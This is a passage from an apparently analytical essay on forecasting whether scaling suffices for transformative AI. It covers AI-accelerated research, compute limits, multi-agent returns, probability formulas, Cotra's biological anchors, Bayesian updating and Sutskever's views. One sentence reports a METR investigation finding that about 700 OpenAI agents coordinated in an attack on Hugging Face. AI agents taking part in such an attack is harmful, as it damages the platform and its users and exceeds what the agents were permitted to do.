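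The unmeasured quantity, the increase in research effort per point, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff are four times as productive now, each of those points added about 9 percent. They would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach 15 percent per point.

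This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, but a newer estimate for the whole training process is tenfold a year. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But the 9 percent figure covers only staff productivity, and staff are only one input to research. If staff account for a third of the cost, as one estimate suggests, and the inputs can partly replace each other, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. It seems likely that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but the estimates are too poor for us to tell how far off it is. The returns are probably rising, since early language models gave researchers almost no help.

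Indirect sufficiency does not require a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI doubled the speed of research and then sped it up no further, the missing ideas would still arrive sooner. METR makes the related point in its review that AI could substantially accelerate research well before automating all of it.

So far, though, such a doubling is hard to find in the results. Epoch's index has kept rising at close to its earlier rate, even though AI has taken over much more of the work. According to the futurist Ramez Naam, Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. AI may therefore be making up for the growing difficulty of research. If so, progress would have slowed without it, but nobody can observe how fast the laboratories would have moved with 2024's tools.

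AI systems could also set off a self-sustaining acceleration in research and still not find the missing ideas. Agents are best at improving something a machine can measure, such as training speed. Suppose a training run consists of two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the cost of the whole run by about 45%, and making it free cuts the cost by only 50%. Research could speed up in this way and then stall, with the ideas still missing.

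Whether AI systems could find a missing idea themselves depends partly on which idea it is. Developers can test for learning after training by checking whether a model keeps a new skill for months without losing old ones. Agents could try thousands of methods against such a test, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions this as a way for narrow progress to turn into broad progress. Agents have already done better than human researchers on several tests with a fixed score. New concepts have no such test, so faster optimisation would help much less in finding them.

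### Compute for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method still has to train models to see whether it works. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that experiments and other development work used the rest. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the supply of chips stays the same, ideas will have to wait to be tested.

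The size of this problem depends on how well good thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for two-thirds, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Then ten times as much thinking increases total effort 2.2-fold (10^(1/3)), and a thousand times as much increases it tenfold. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, extra thinking adds nothing once all the chips are in use. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

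OpenAI's figures suggest that compute already limits its research. Naam calculates from them that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments it ran grew only 1.6-fold. Some of the extra tokens went on debugging and other help that doesn't show up in the number of experiments, and the experiments may have become better or larger. But most of the extra AI work clearly didn't lead to more experiments. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

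AI systems that do research also need the same chips as the experiments they run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it did not give the starting share.

Better judgement could ease the shortage of compute. A researcher who can predict that an experiment will fail doesn't need to run it, and one who tests ideas on small models can test many more. But small tests can miss ideas whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. Growth in compute may also slow after 2028, just when AI systems may have become good enough at research to use more of it.

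### A million agents working in parallel

Optimists often answer doubts about a single agent by saying that a company can run millions. Some models of an intelligence explosion assume that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Another model, from 2026, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. In an October 2026 essay, Naam argues these assumptions are far too generous. He thinks extra agents greatly help a group get through many problems quickly, but do much less to help it solve harder ones.

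His evidence is a set of experiments with groups of agents. He compares the gains measured on harder problems with the gains those models assume, first for a hundred agents and then extrapolated to a billion. In the clearest results from larger groups, the gains were logarithmic or weaker. With logarithmic gains, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 100. In some experiments, the gains flattened even sooner. He admits the experiments are imperfect and would like more of them. The extrapolation from a hundred agents to a billion covers seven powers of ten, so it shows how much the optimistic assumptions need defending but is a poor guide to what a billion agents would do.

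A simple example shows why we might expect logarithmic returns when agents work separately. Suppose a single agent's chance of solving each problem in a collection ranges from one in ten to one in ten billion, with equal numbers of problems at each power of ten. A group of agents will usually solve the problems where a single agent's chance is better than one divided by the size of the group. Ten thousand agents would therefore solve about 40 percent of the problems, and a hundred thousand would solve about 50 percent. Extra agents don't help if none of them would ever propose the concept a problem needs, which is more likely when they are all copies of one model.

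The Navier–Stokes proof is the most obvious counterexample to any strong reading of Naam's claim. In four days, its 10,000 agents did as much work as one agent could do in a hundred years, so in practice the problem was solved only because they were so fast. The proof doesn't refute the claim about diminishing returns, because we have only one run and don't know what a thousand agents would have achieved in the same time. The agents could also check a finished proof by machine, whereas an AI laboratory with 10,000 proposals for a new way to learn would have to train models to find the good one.

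Large groups of AI agents can also coordinate. In its August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part and that agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. But the search for a new concept often lacks the quick feedback that comes from each attempt to break into a computer system.

Groups might do better if their members were not copies of one another. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Position* that specialised agents can learn far more efficiently than one general model. In their analysis, a general model learning a function of D variables needs about 10^D times as much data to reduce its error tenfold, while specialists that each handle only d variables need about 10^d times as much. With D = 20 and d = 5, that is 10^20 times as much data for the general model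 and 100,000 times as much for the specialists. However, the result assumes that the problem divides cleanly into parts, that something sends each part to the right specialist, and that the general model can't discover the division itself. Researchers who are missing a concept usually don't know how to divide the problem, and finding the division may be most of the discovery.

### Setting the probability

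A forecaster can extend the earlier model of discovery by estimating how much AI speeds up the search. If AI does a share f of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole search goes 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times faster. If execution is half of the search and AI speeds up only that half, the search can become at most twice as fast, however fast the agents are. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times faster, the search becomes about five times faster, but that 90 percent must include much of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

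The table applies this to the 2040 deadline, assuming that an idea takes three years to prove at full scale and so has to arrive by the end of 2037. The other assumptions are that the speed-up starts at the end of 2028 and that, without AI, advances are equally likely to come once every three years or once every fifteen.

| Speed of the search after 2028 | One missing idea in use by 2040 | Two missing ideas in use by 2040 |
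|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 52% |
| Twice as fast | 87% | 69% |
| Five times as fast | 98% | 91% |

Scaling should get credit for only part of these percentages, because under the rule adopted earlier, an idea counts towards indirect sufficiency only if people would not have found it in time without AI. The top row is therefore the baseline, and a twofold speed-up adds 12 percentage points to it if one idea is missing and 16 or 17 if two are.

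The hardest part is deciding how likely each speed-up is. Reasonable weights are 40 percent for no change, 40 percent for twice as fast and 20 percent for five times as fast. The weight on no change reflects the lack of any visible acceleration, the rejected papers and the shortage of compute. The weight on a doubling reflects how much of the execution is already done by agents. Published forecasts allow for a large speed-up but differ on how likely it is. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as extra computing power) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

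With these weights, the chance that the missing ideas are in use by 2040 is 84 percent if there is one and 67 percent if there are two. Scaling accounts for 9 of those percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. Someone who assumes that direct sufficiency fails could therefore give indirect sufficiency a probability of about 10 to 15 percent by 2040. This is low mainly because people would probably find one or two ideas by then anyway. A forecaster who credits scaling with every idea found after 2028, on the grounds that AI will take part in nearly all research by that year, would get 50 to 60 percent from the same assumptions.

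The weights should also depend on how deep the missing ideas are. AI could help most if such ideas are rare, but it is probably worst at finding rare ones. Suppose the weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent when ideas come once every fifteen years, and 20, 50 and 30 percent when they come once every three. Each speed-up has the same average chance as before, but the credit for scaling falls to 6 points for one missing idea and 11 for two.

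In the same model, scaling adds nothing to the chance of having a missing idea in use by the end of 2031, because ideas would have to arrive by the end of 2028, before the speed-up begins. If a fivefold speed-up started immediately, the chance of having one missing idea in use by then would rise from 31 to 73 percent. A forecaster who expects AI to fix a stalled recipe within five years therefore has to believe either that a large speed-up in the search for new ideas has practically begun, or that AI will also greatly shorten the time needed to prove an idea at scale.

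## Combining the estimates into a probability and updating it

Once a forecaster has estimated how likely scaling is to be enough by itself, and how likely AI systems are to find whatever is missing if it isn't, one formula combines the two:

P(scaling suffices by a date) = d + (1 − d) × i

Here d is the probability of direct sufficiency by that date, and i is the probability that scaled AI systems find the missing ideas in time if direct sufficiency fails. The probability that it fails is 1 − d, so i is multiplied by 1 − d.

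Suppose the date is the end of 2040, d is 30 percent and i is 35 percent. Indirect sufficiency then adds 0.7 × 0.35, or 24.5 percentage points, for a total of 54.5 percent. As in the earlier example of 40 and 60 percent, the forecaster's probability is above 50 percent only if indirect sufficiency counts.

### Choosing the two inputs

If the growth figures given earlier hold, developers will make a little less than three tenfold increases in training compute between 2026 and 2040. If d is 30 percent, each tenfold increase, along with the routine engineering of the same period, has about a 12 percent chance of being enough when the earlier ones weren't. A d of 15 percent implies about 6 percent per increase, and a d of 50 percent implies the 22 percent calculated earlier. All of these seem believable. The recent results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games support the upper part of the range.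 Someone who doubts that models will learn a job over several months, or form new concepts, without a fundamental advance would favour the lower part.

The value of i depends heavily on which ideas scaling gets credit for. The earlier estimates for 2040 were 10 to 15 percent if it gets credit only for ideas that people would otherwise have missed, and 50 to 60 percent if it gets credit for every idea found after 2028. An i of 35 percent is roughly halfway between these and would suit someone who splits the credit when people and AI systems find an idea together.

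| | i = 15% | i = 35% | i = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 15% | 28% | 45% | 66% |
| d = 30% | 40.5% | 54.5% | 72% |
| d = 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The total runs from 28 to 80 percent, and someone who prefers imprecise credences could report that range. Near the middle of the table, adding ten points to d raises the total by 6.5 points, and adding ten points to i raises it by 7. So the chance that AI systems will do original research affects the total about as much as the chance that scaling will be enough without it, though people argue far more about the second.

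The rule for giving credit can determine whether someone's total is above or below 50 percent. If i is 12 percent, the total exceeds 50 percent only when d is above 43 percent, but if i is 55 percent, it does so even when d is zero.

It is easy to overestimate i by forgetting that it covers only the cases where the recipe is not enough by itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that scaled AI will become a good enough researcher to find missing ideas. In the 30 percent of cases where the recipe is enough, AI would very probably be that good, say 90 percent of the time. Those cases account for 27 of the 50 percentage points. The other 23 come from the remaining 70 percent of cases, so i is about 33 percent. It is lower than 50 percent because the weakness that keeps AI from transforming the world may well keep it from doing original research too.

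Direct sufficiency can also fail when no idea is missing, because AI must change the world to count as transformative, and companies may adopt it slowly. New ideas about learning would do little to speed up adoption. If slow adoption accounts for a quarter of the failures, i falls from 35 to 26 percent and the total from 54.5 to 48 percent.

### Allowing for mistakes in the reasoning

All of these totals assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for model doubt, the chance that it isn't:

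P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

When an expert calculates the probability of an event X, the result is only P(X | A), the probability of X given that the expert's argument is sound (A). Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

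Suppose a forecaster has 80 percent trust in the reasoning behind the 54.5 percent estimate for scaling, and would estimate 25 percent if that reasoning turned out to be worthless. The combined probability is 0.8 × 54.5 + 0.2 × 25, or about 49 percent.

Trust of 80 percent can be reasonable even though the arithmetic is so simple, because Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

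In a forecast about scaling, the theory might be that progress divides into compute, routine engineering and a few missing ideas. The model includes the choice of d and i and the rule for giving credit. If someone gives the theory a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model a 90 percent chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculation a 99 percent chance of being correct, their overall trust in the forecast is about 80 percent.

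Ord and colleagues developed the method for extremely low probabilities, where a small chance of error can be much larger than the estimate. With an estimate near fifty percent, even 20 percent doubt moves the total by only six points. The method matters far more for the essay that put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 well below one in a thousand. A reader who trusts that argument 95 percent, and would otherwise give AGI by then only a 5 percent chance, should still put the chance at one in four hundred or higher.

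### Where a fallback number can come from

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound. One option is a forecast that ignores the details of current AI, such as Davidson's 8 percent, although that figure is for AGI by any method by 2036. Using it would make the total 45 percent. Someone with no idea what to expect might choose 50 percent, for a total of 54 percent. Another option is a forecast from someone who reasons differently. Patel's 70 percent would make the total 58 percent, but he used much of the same evidence, so his number could be wrong for the same reasons.

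The 25 percent fallback in the example is a compromise between Davidson's figure and 50 percent. With 80 percent trust, the total stays between 44 and 64 percent whatever the fallback is, and it exceeds 50 percent only if the fallback is above 32 percent. It would be hard to argue for a fallback of 25 percent over 35, so it isn't worth arguing about which side of 50 percent the total is on.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If they have already adjusted d towards a more cautious figure because their whole view of AI might be wrong, they should use the unadjusted d in this formula.

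A second argument can reduce the doubt if it might hold even when the main one fails. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because it gives three separate reasons not to fear black holes. Forecasts about AI seldom reduce doubt in this way, because most of them extend the same few trends.

### How the biological anchors forecast treated missing ideas

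The best-known attempt to forecast transformative AI from compute is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Some earlier forecasters had expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the human brain cost about $1,000 or $10,000. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said these forecasters had underestimated the cost of finding a program for that computer to run. In deep learning, developers find the program by training a network, so she tried to estimate how much compute the training would take.

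She asked when a developer could afford to train one model that, running in many copies, would make the world economy grow ten times faster. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she first estimated how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could afford that much. She based the compute estimate on six comparisons with biology, the "biological anchors", and gave each a weight.

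| Comparison | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
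| All the computation in the evolution of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Task length is roughly the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to the network has improved it. Short tasks take up to about 17 minutes, medium tasks up to 12 days, and long tasks up to 32 years. Cotra regarded task length as the largest source of uncertainty.

To estimate when developers could afford this much compute, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that budgets would eventually reach 1 percent of the largest country's economic output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. With these assumptions, she estimated about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

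Cotra expected researchers to have new ideas, but her calculation treats an idea mainly as a reduction in the compute required. That works for the transformer, whose benefit researchers can express this way, but much less well for an ability that today's training can't produce at any affordable size. Her 10 percent for "more than any of these" leaves some room for such an ability. She also mentioned "breakthrough" progress, which would make a practically impossible training run feasible. Epoch AI reports that she thought her probabilities for later dates were too low, because by then researchers would probably have found routes that didn't rely on scaling up the methods of 2020.

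Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, criticised the whole approach in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Yudkowsky didn't believe that comparisons with biology could show how much compute a machine needs. He also expected a paradigm shift that nobody could treat as just a gain in efficiency. Similarly, someone who predicted the date of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 by extending earlier trends in engine efficiency would have missed most of what made flight possible.

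Yudkowsky expected AGI to arrive before Cotra's median date whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly. He thought that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first.

The earlier estimates for 2040 show how much such alternatives could matter. With two missing ideas, the chance of having both in use was 67 percent, but scaling accounted for only 14 of those percentage points. With d at 30 percent, the probability that scaling suffices is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.14, or about 40 percent. If having the ideas in use is enough, the probability of transformative AI from any source is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.67, or about 77 percent.

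### How the forecast has fared

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check Cotra's dates yet. But 2050 now looks late to many forecasters, and in 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Alexander thinks her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, when later estimates put the gain at about 200 percent. She based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, then lowered it because researchers had been able to optimise directly for that test. She said this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

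Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. Her middle estimate for a brain-sized network, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is 100 billion times the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. Effective compute would grow that much by 2040 at 3.6-fold a year, or by early 2031 at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress gives about 8.3-fold a year and a date of 2032. These dates don't account for the expected slowdown in compute or the spread of her other estimates. Even so, when Crox put the newer data into a later version of the model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030.

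The stranger parts of Cotra's report had surprisingly little effect on its forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out. According to Alexander, keeping only the human-brain comparison, with tasks of hours to days, gives nearly the same forecast.

Alexander thinks events so far support Cotra's assumption that progress would be smooth and measurable. He sees one important change of trend since her report, when models began to use much more compute to answer questions around 2024. He doesn't count this as the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind, but he credits Yudkowsky for expecting AGI before 2050. His verdict seems fair for now, though it relies on current forecasts, which could all be wrong in the same direction. Crox's figure for algorithms also probably includes gains from the transformer that depend on growth in compute, so it may not hold if that growth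 slows.

Cotra told Filan that she expected errors from outside her model to be smaller than the uncertainty inside it, because her estimates of the required compute covered about 22 powers of ten. The largest known error was inside the model, but the wide compute range gave little protection against it because she had used a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for this. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts, so in this case allowing properly for errors in the model would have raised the probability of early AGI.

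People who use d and i could make the same mistake by giving a wide range to the input they have studied and a single value to the one they haven't. The neglected input is usually i, because there are decades of data on compute, but researchers have barely begun to measure whether agents can do original research.

### Updating when a barrier falls

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how much to change a probability in response to new evidence. The forecaster multiplies the current odds of a claim by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

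Suppose someone gives direct sufficiency a 40 percent chance, which is odds of 2 to 3. Then a larger model learns a skill that critics said models couldn't learn without a new idea. If this was 80 percent likely given sufficiency and 50 percent likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 gives 3.2 to 3, or a probability of about 52 percent.

Overcoming a famous barrier adds only twelve points because the success was fairly likely even if the recipe was insufficient. The recipe could learn that skill and still lack something else. The update is much larger for someone who had been sure the barrier was real. If they had given the success only a 10 percent chance if the recipe was insufficient, the same evidence raises their probability that it is sufficient from 40 to 84 percent.

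If the skill had still been missing at the deadline, the probability would have fallen from 40 to 21 percent. This change is larger than the rise to 52 percent because failure was less expected. Before the result is known, there is a 62 percent chance of ending at 52 percent and a 38 percent chance of ending at 21 percent, which gives a weighted average of 40 percent.

### Updating when fast growth ends

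The other example updates on transformative AI failing to arrive. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent probability that scaling suffices. If it does, they think there is a 70 percent chance that it will have produced transformative AI by the time compute stops growing fast. If it doesn't, they allow a 5 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by then anyway because people find a missing idea. Now suppose fast growth ends without transformative AI. That outcome had a 30 percent chance if scaling suffices and a 95 percent chance otherwise, so the probability that scaling suffices falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.475), or 24 percent.

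Forecasters can make this update gradually, before the period ends. If the period lasts four years and the yearly chances are constant, the probability should fall from 50 to 43 percent after one year without success, then to 36, 30 and 24 percent. Staying at 50 percent after three such years is justified only if other evidence has offset the decline.

The 70 percent is probably too high for a 2040 deadline. On the earlier growth figures, only about 1.1 of the nearly three tenfold increases come before the slowdown in 2028. If each tenfold increase has the same chance of being enough when the earlier ones weren't, then scaling that is enough by 2040 has about a 47 percent chance of succeeding by 2028. Using 47 percent instead of 70, the probability falls only to 36 percent.

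How far to update also depends on the reason for the slowdown. If investors stop paying because larger models have disappointed them, that is further evidence that scaling alone is not enough. If governments or companies halt scaling for safety reasons, developers will have tried less of it than expected, so the lack of success is weaker evidence.

### Observations to choose in advance

Before an event happens, forecasters should write down how likely they think it is in each case, so that they don't decide what it means only after seeing it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks without help or automates over half of AI research. They expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more.

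The table below applies this approach to sufficiency, starting with d at 30 percent and i at 35 percent. The probabilities are illustrative guesses that readers can replace with their own.

| Observation | Input | Chance if sufficient | Chance if not | Input if it happens | Input if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, a model matches ordinary people on a new kind of reasoning test on the day of the test's release | d | 60% | 25% | 51% | 19% |
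| By the end of 2028, an agent with only routine changes to its training improves at an office job over three months as much as a new employee | d | 65% | 20% | 58% | 16% |
| By the end of 2029, a training run costing over $10 billion brings no improvement on unfamiliar tasks with many dependent steps | d | 10% | 35% | 11% | 37% |
| By the end of 2027, reviewers who don't know who wrote them accept most of the papers that agents write on open research questions | i | 80% | 40% | 52% | 15% |
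| By the end of 2029, rival laboratories adopt a new method of learning that an AI system proposed | i | 50% | 10% | 73% | 23% |

For example, if i stayed the same, a success on the new reasoning test would raise d to 51 percent and the total from 54.5 to 68 percent. Rows about the same input overlap, so a forecaster who sees two of these events should ask how surprising the second was, given the first.

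Guesses about benchmarks need particular care. Sarma and colleagues describe an exercise that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) kept underestimating how fast test scores would rise. A forecaster who underestimates routine progress will overreact when it happens. For example, if the 25 percent in the table's top row should be 45 percent, a success raises d only to 36 percent.

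Other news, such as the higher benchmark scores that both camps already expect, should hardly change the estimate. Rising investment is also weak evidence, since the companies that spend the most also make many of the boldest predictions, and some may be spending only because they fear falling behind competitors.

Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such indicators trigger a policy automatically. AI has passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them. Committing to a change of belief is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right response in advance.

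### Common errors

A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of everything transformative AI needs will get too low an estimate if the required abilities have causes in common, as they probably do. Suppose it needs eight abilities and scaling has an 80 percent chance of producing each. If the abilities are independent, the chance of getting all eight is about 17 percent. Now suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the scaling recipe is broadly sound, in which case it has a 97 percent chance of producing each ability independently, and otherwise a 40 percent chance. Each ability still has about an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of getting all eight rises to about 55 percent. The sceptic's list may also include abilities that transformative AI doesn't need, because developers may find ways to work around them.

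Optimists can make the opposite mistake with a list of possible solutions. Ten workarounds with a 20 percent chance each seem to give an 89 percent chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the real chance could be little better than 20 percent. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's argument that AGI will come early by one route or another, because a fall in investment could slow both scaling and the search for alternatives.

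People also count one trend several times. Time horizons, capability indexes and benchmark scores all measure the same few models. Suppose someone starts with a 40 percent probability that scaling suffices, and rapid progress on any one measure is twice as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Treating rapid progress on three such measures as separate evidence raises the probability to 84 percent. If the three amount to one piece of evidence, it should rise only to 57 percent.

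Forecasts made by different methods may not be independent. Sarma and colleagues report that the typical forecast for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, while expert surveys and models of compute also moved to earlier dates. They treat this agreement as strengthening the signal, and it does to some extent, but the people behind these forecasts were watching the same model releases. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

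The last common error is changing the definition of a fundamental advance after the event, which either side can do to protect its prediction. In their argument over biological anchors, Yudkowsky and Cotra had no agreed test for what would count as a paradigm shift. In 2026, Alexander therefore had to decide whether the change in 2024 was large enough, using his own reading of what Yudkowsky had meant. Someone who thinks reasoning models were a new paradigm could conclude from the same events that Yudkowsky's prediction had come true.

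## Dividing effort between scaling and fundamental research

The best use of a funder's next dollar depends on both how likely scaling is to be enough and how much others have already spent on scaling and on basic research. If nearly everyone else backs scaling, a funder who gives it a 60 percent chance of being enough can still have good reason to pay for basic research.

Suppose each doubling of spending on an approach improves its results by the same amount. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the chance that the approach is the one that matters, divided by the amount already spent on it. If scaling has a 60 percent chance and basic research 40 percent, and $95 of every $100 goes to scaling, the next dollar is worth about 13 times as much in basic research (0.4/5) as in scaling (0.6/95). The best split would be 60 to 40, and only someone more than 95 percent sure of scaling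 should want to move more money into it.

Basic research loses its advantage if doubling its budget does less than a thirteenth as much good as doubling the budget for scaling. That could happen if the field is short of original thinkers, as Benson-Tilsen believes, because extra money might just raise their salaries. The two budgets also overlap, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. Still, basic research would keep its advantage even if doubling its budget did much less good than doubling the budget for scaling.

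Funders can divide their money badly even when they all estimate the odds correctly. Suppose ten funders each have $10 million and all think scaling has a 60 percent chance of working. If each backs the likelier approach without considering the others' choices, scaling gets the whole $100 million and fundamental research gets nothing. Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* makes the same point about safety projects that would take thirty years, arguing that they get no funding because every funder starts with projects that would help within ten years.

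### Sutskever's argument

The best-known call for a return to basic research came from Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, when researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. From roughly 2020 to 2025, he said, companies scaled up one recipe, pretraining. He said the age of research has now returned, "just with big computers".

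He thinks companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment. A company that buys more data and compute for a proven recipe knows it will get a better model, whereas one that asks its researchers to discover something may get nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and models are already very large. He expects making them 100 times larger would make a difference, but doesn't believe it would transform everything. On the growth figures given earlier, training compute will increase a little less than a thousandfold by 2040, so anyone who agrees with him should probably give direct sufficiency a low probability.

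Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people, meaning what they learn from one task helps them too little with others. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that does well on hard tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by basing training tasks on the tests they want their models to do well on.

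Sutskever thinks people probably have a better way of learning than AI models do, and not just a better starting point from evolution. He accepts that evolution helps explain why people learn quickly when a task depends on sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is so good. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for people to have evolved abilities specifically for them. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as planning, may also help with mathematics.

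Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A model could then learn from a mistake before the task is finished and graded. However, he thinks developers could get the same results without value functions, only more slowly. By the test suggested earlier, value functions are therefore routine engineering, whereas a fix for poor generalisation would be a fundamental advance. Sutskever has ideas for such a fix but won't discuss them in public. He also admits that brain cells may do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder.

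Ilya Sutskever complained that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". In the 1990s, researchers had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them convincingly. He thinks ideas are now scarce, and that testing one doesn't take the largest computer. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. But Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him, pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only as people tested it with increasing amounts of compute, so researchers may not be able to recognise its successor from small experiments.

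Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He thinks companies using current methods could earn enormous revenue until then, even if their progress stalls.

### His interest in the argument, and his record since

Sutskever has a large financial interest in being right. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, and it had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that those companies divide their compute among many projects, while SSI can concentrate on research. Investors need to believe something like this to fund SSI, whether or not it is true, and outsiders can't check it because he is secretive. But he turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company, which suggests he believes it himself.

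His emphasis has changed. He was still at OpenAI during an earlier interview with Patel, who titled part of it "New ideas are overrated". If that was a fair summary, his opinion on both occasions suited the company he worked for at the time.

Three days after the 2025 interview, Sutskever posted that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The Decoder described the post as walking back his comments. The post contradicts his prediction in the interview that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but he had also told Patel that they would keep improving without becoming the right kind of system. He still claims that something is missing, and a year of better models can't refute that unless he says what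 it is.

In July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that the deal should increase SSI's training capacity tenfold, and that Nvidia agreed only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research. Sutskever said he now had research worth scaling. In a statement quoted by The Insider (2026), he said SSI's work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Nvidia's investment is some evidence that the research is good, but Nvidia also gains a customer for its chips.

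SSI had no product at the time and had given no public demonstration in two years. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion. The company's existence adds little to Sutskever's argument until outsiders can test something it has made.

GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games somewhat weaken his claim about generalisation, but they don't show whether a model can learn a job over several months, which is closer to what he means.

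### Keeping a variety of approaches

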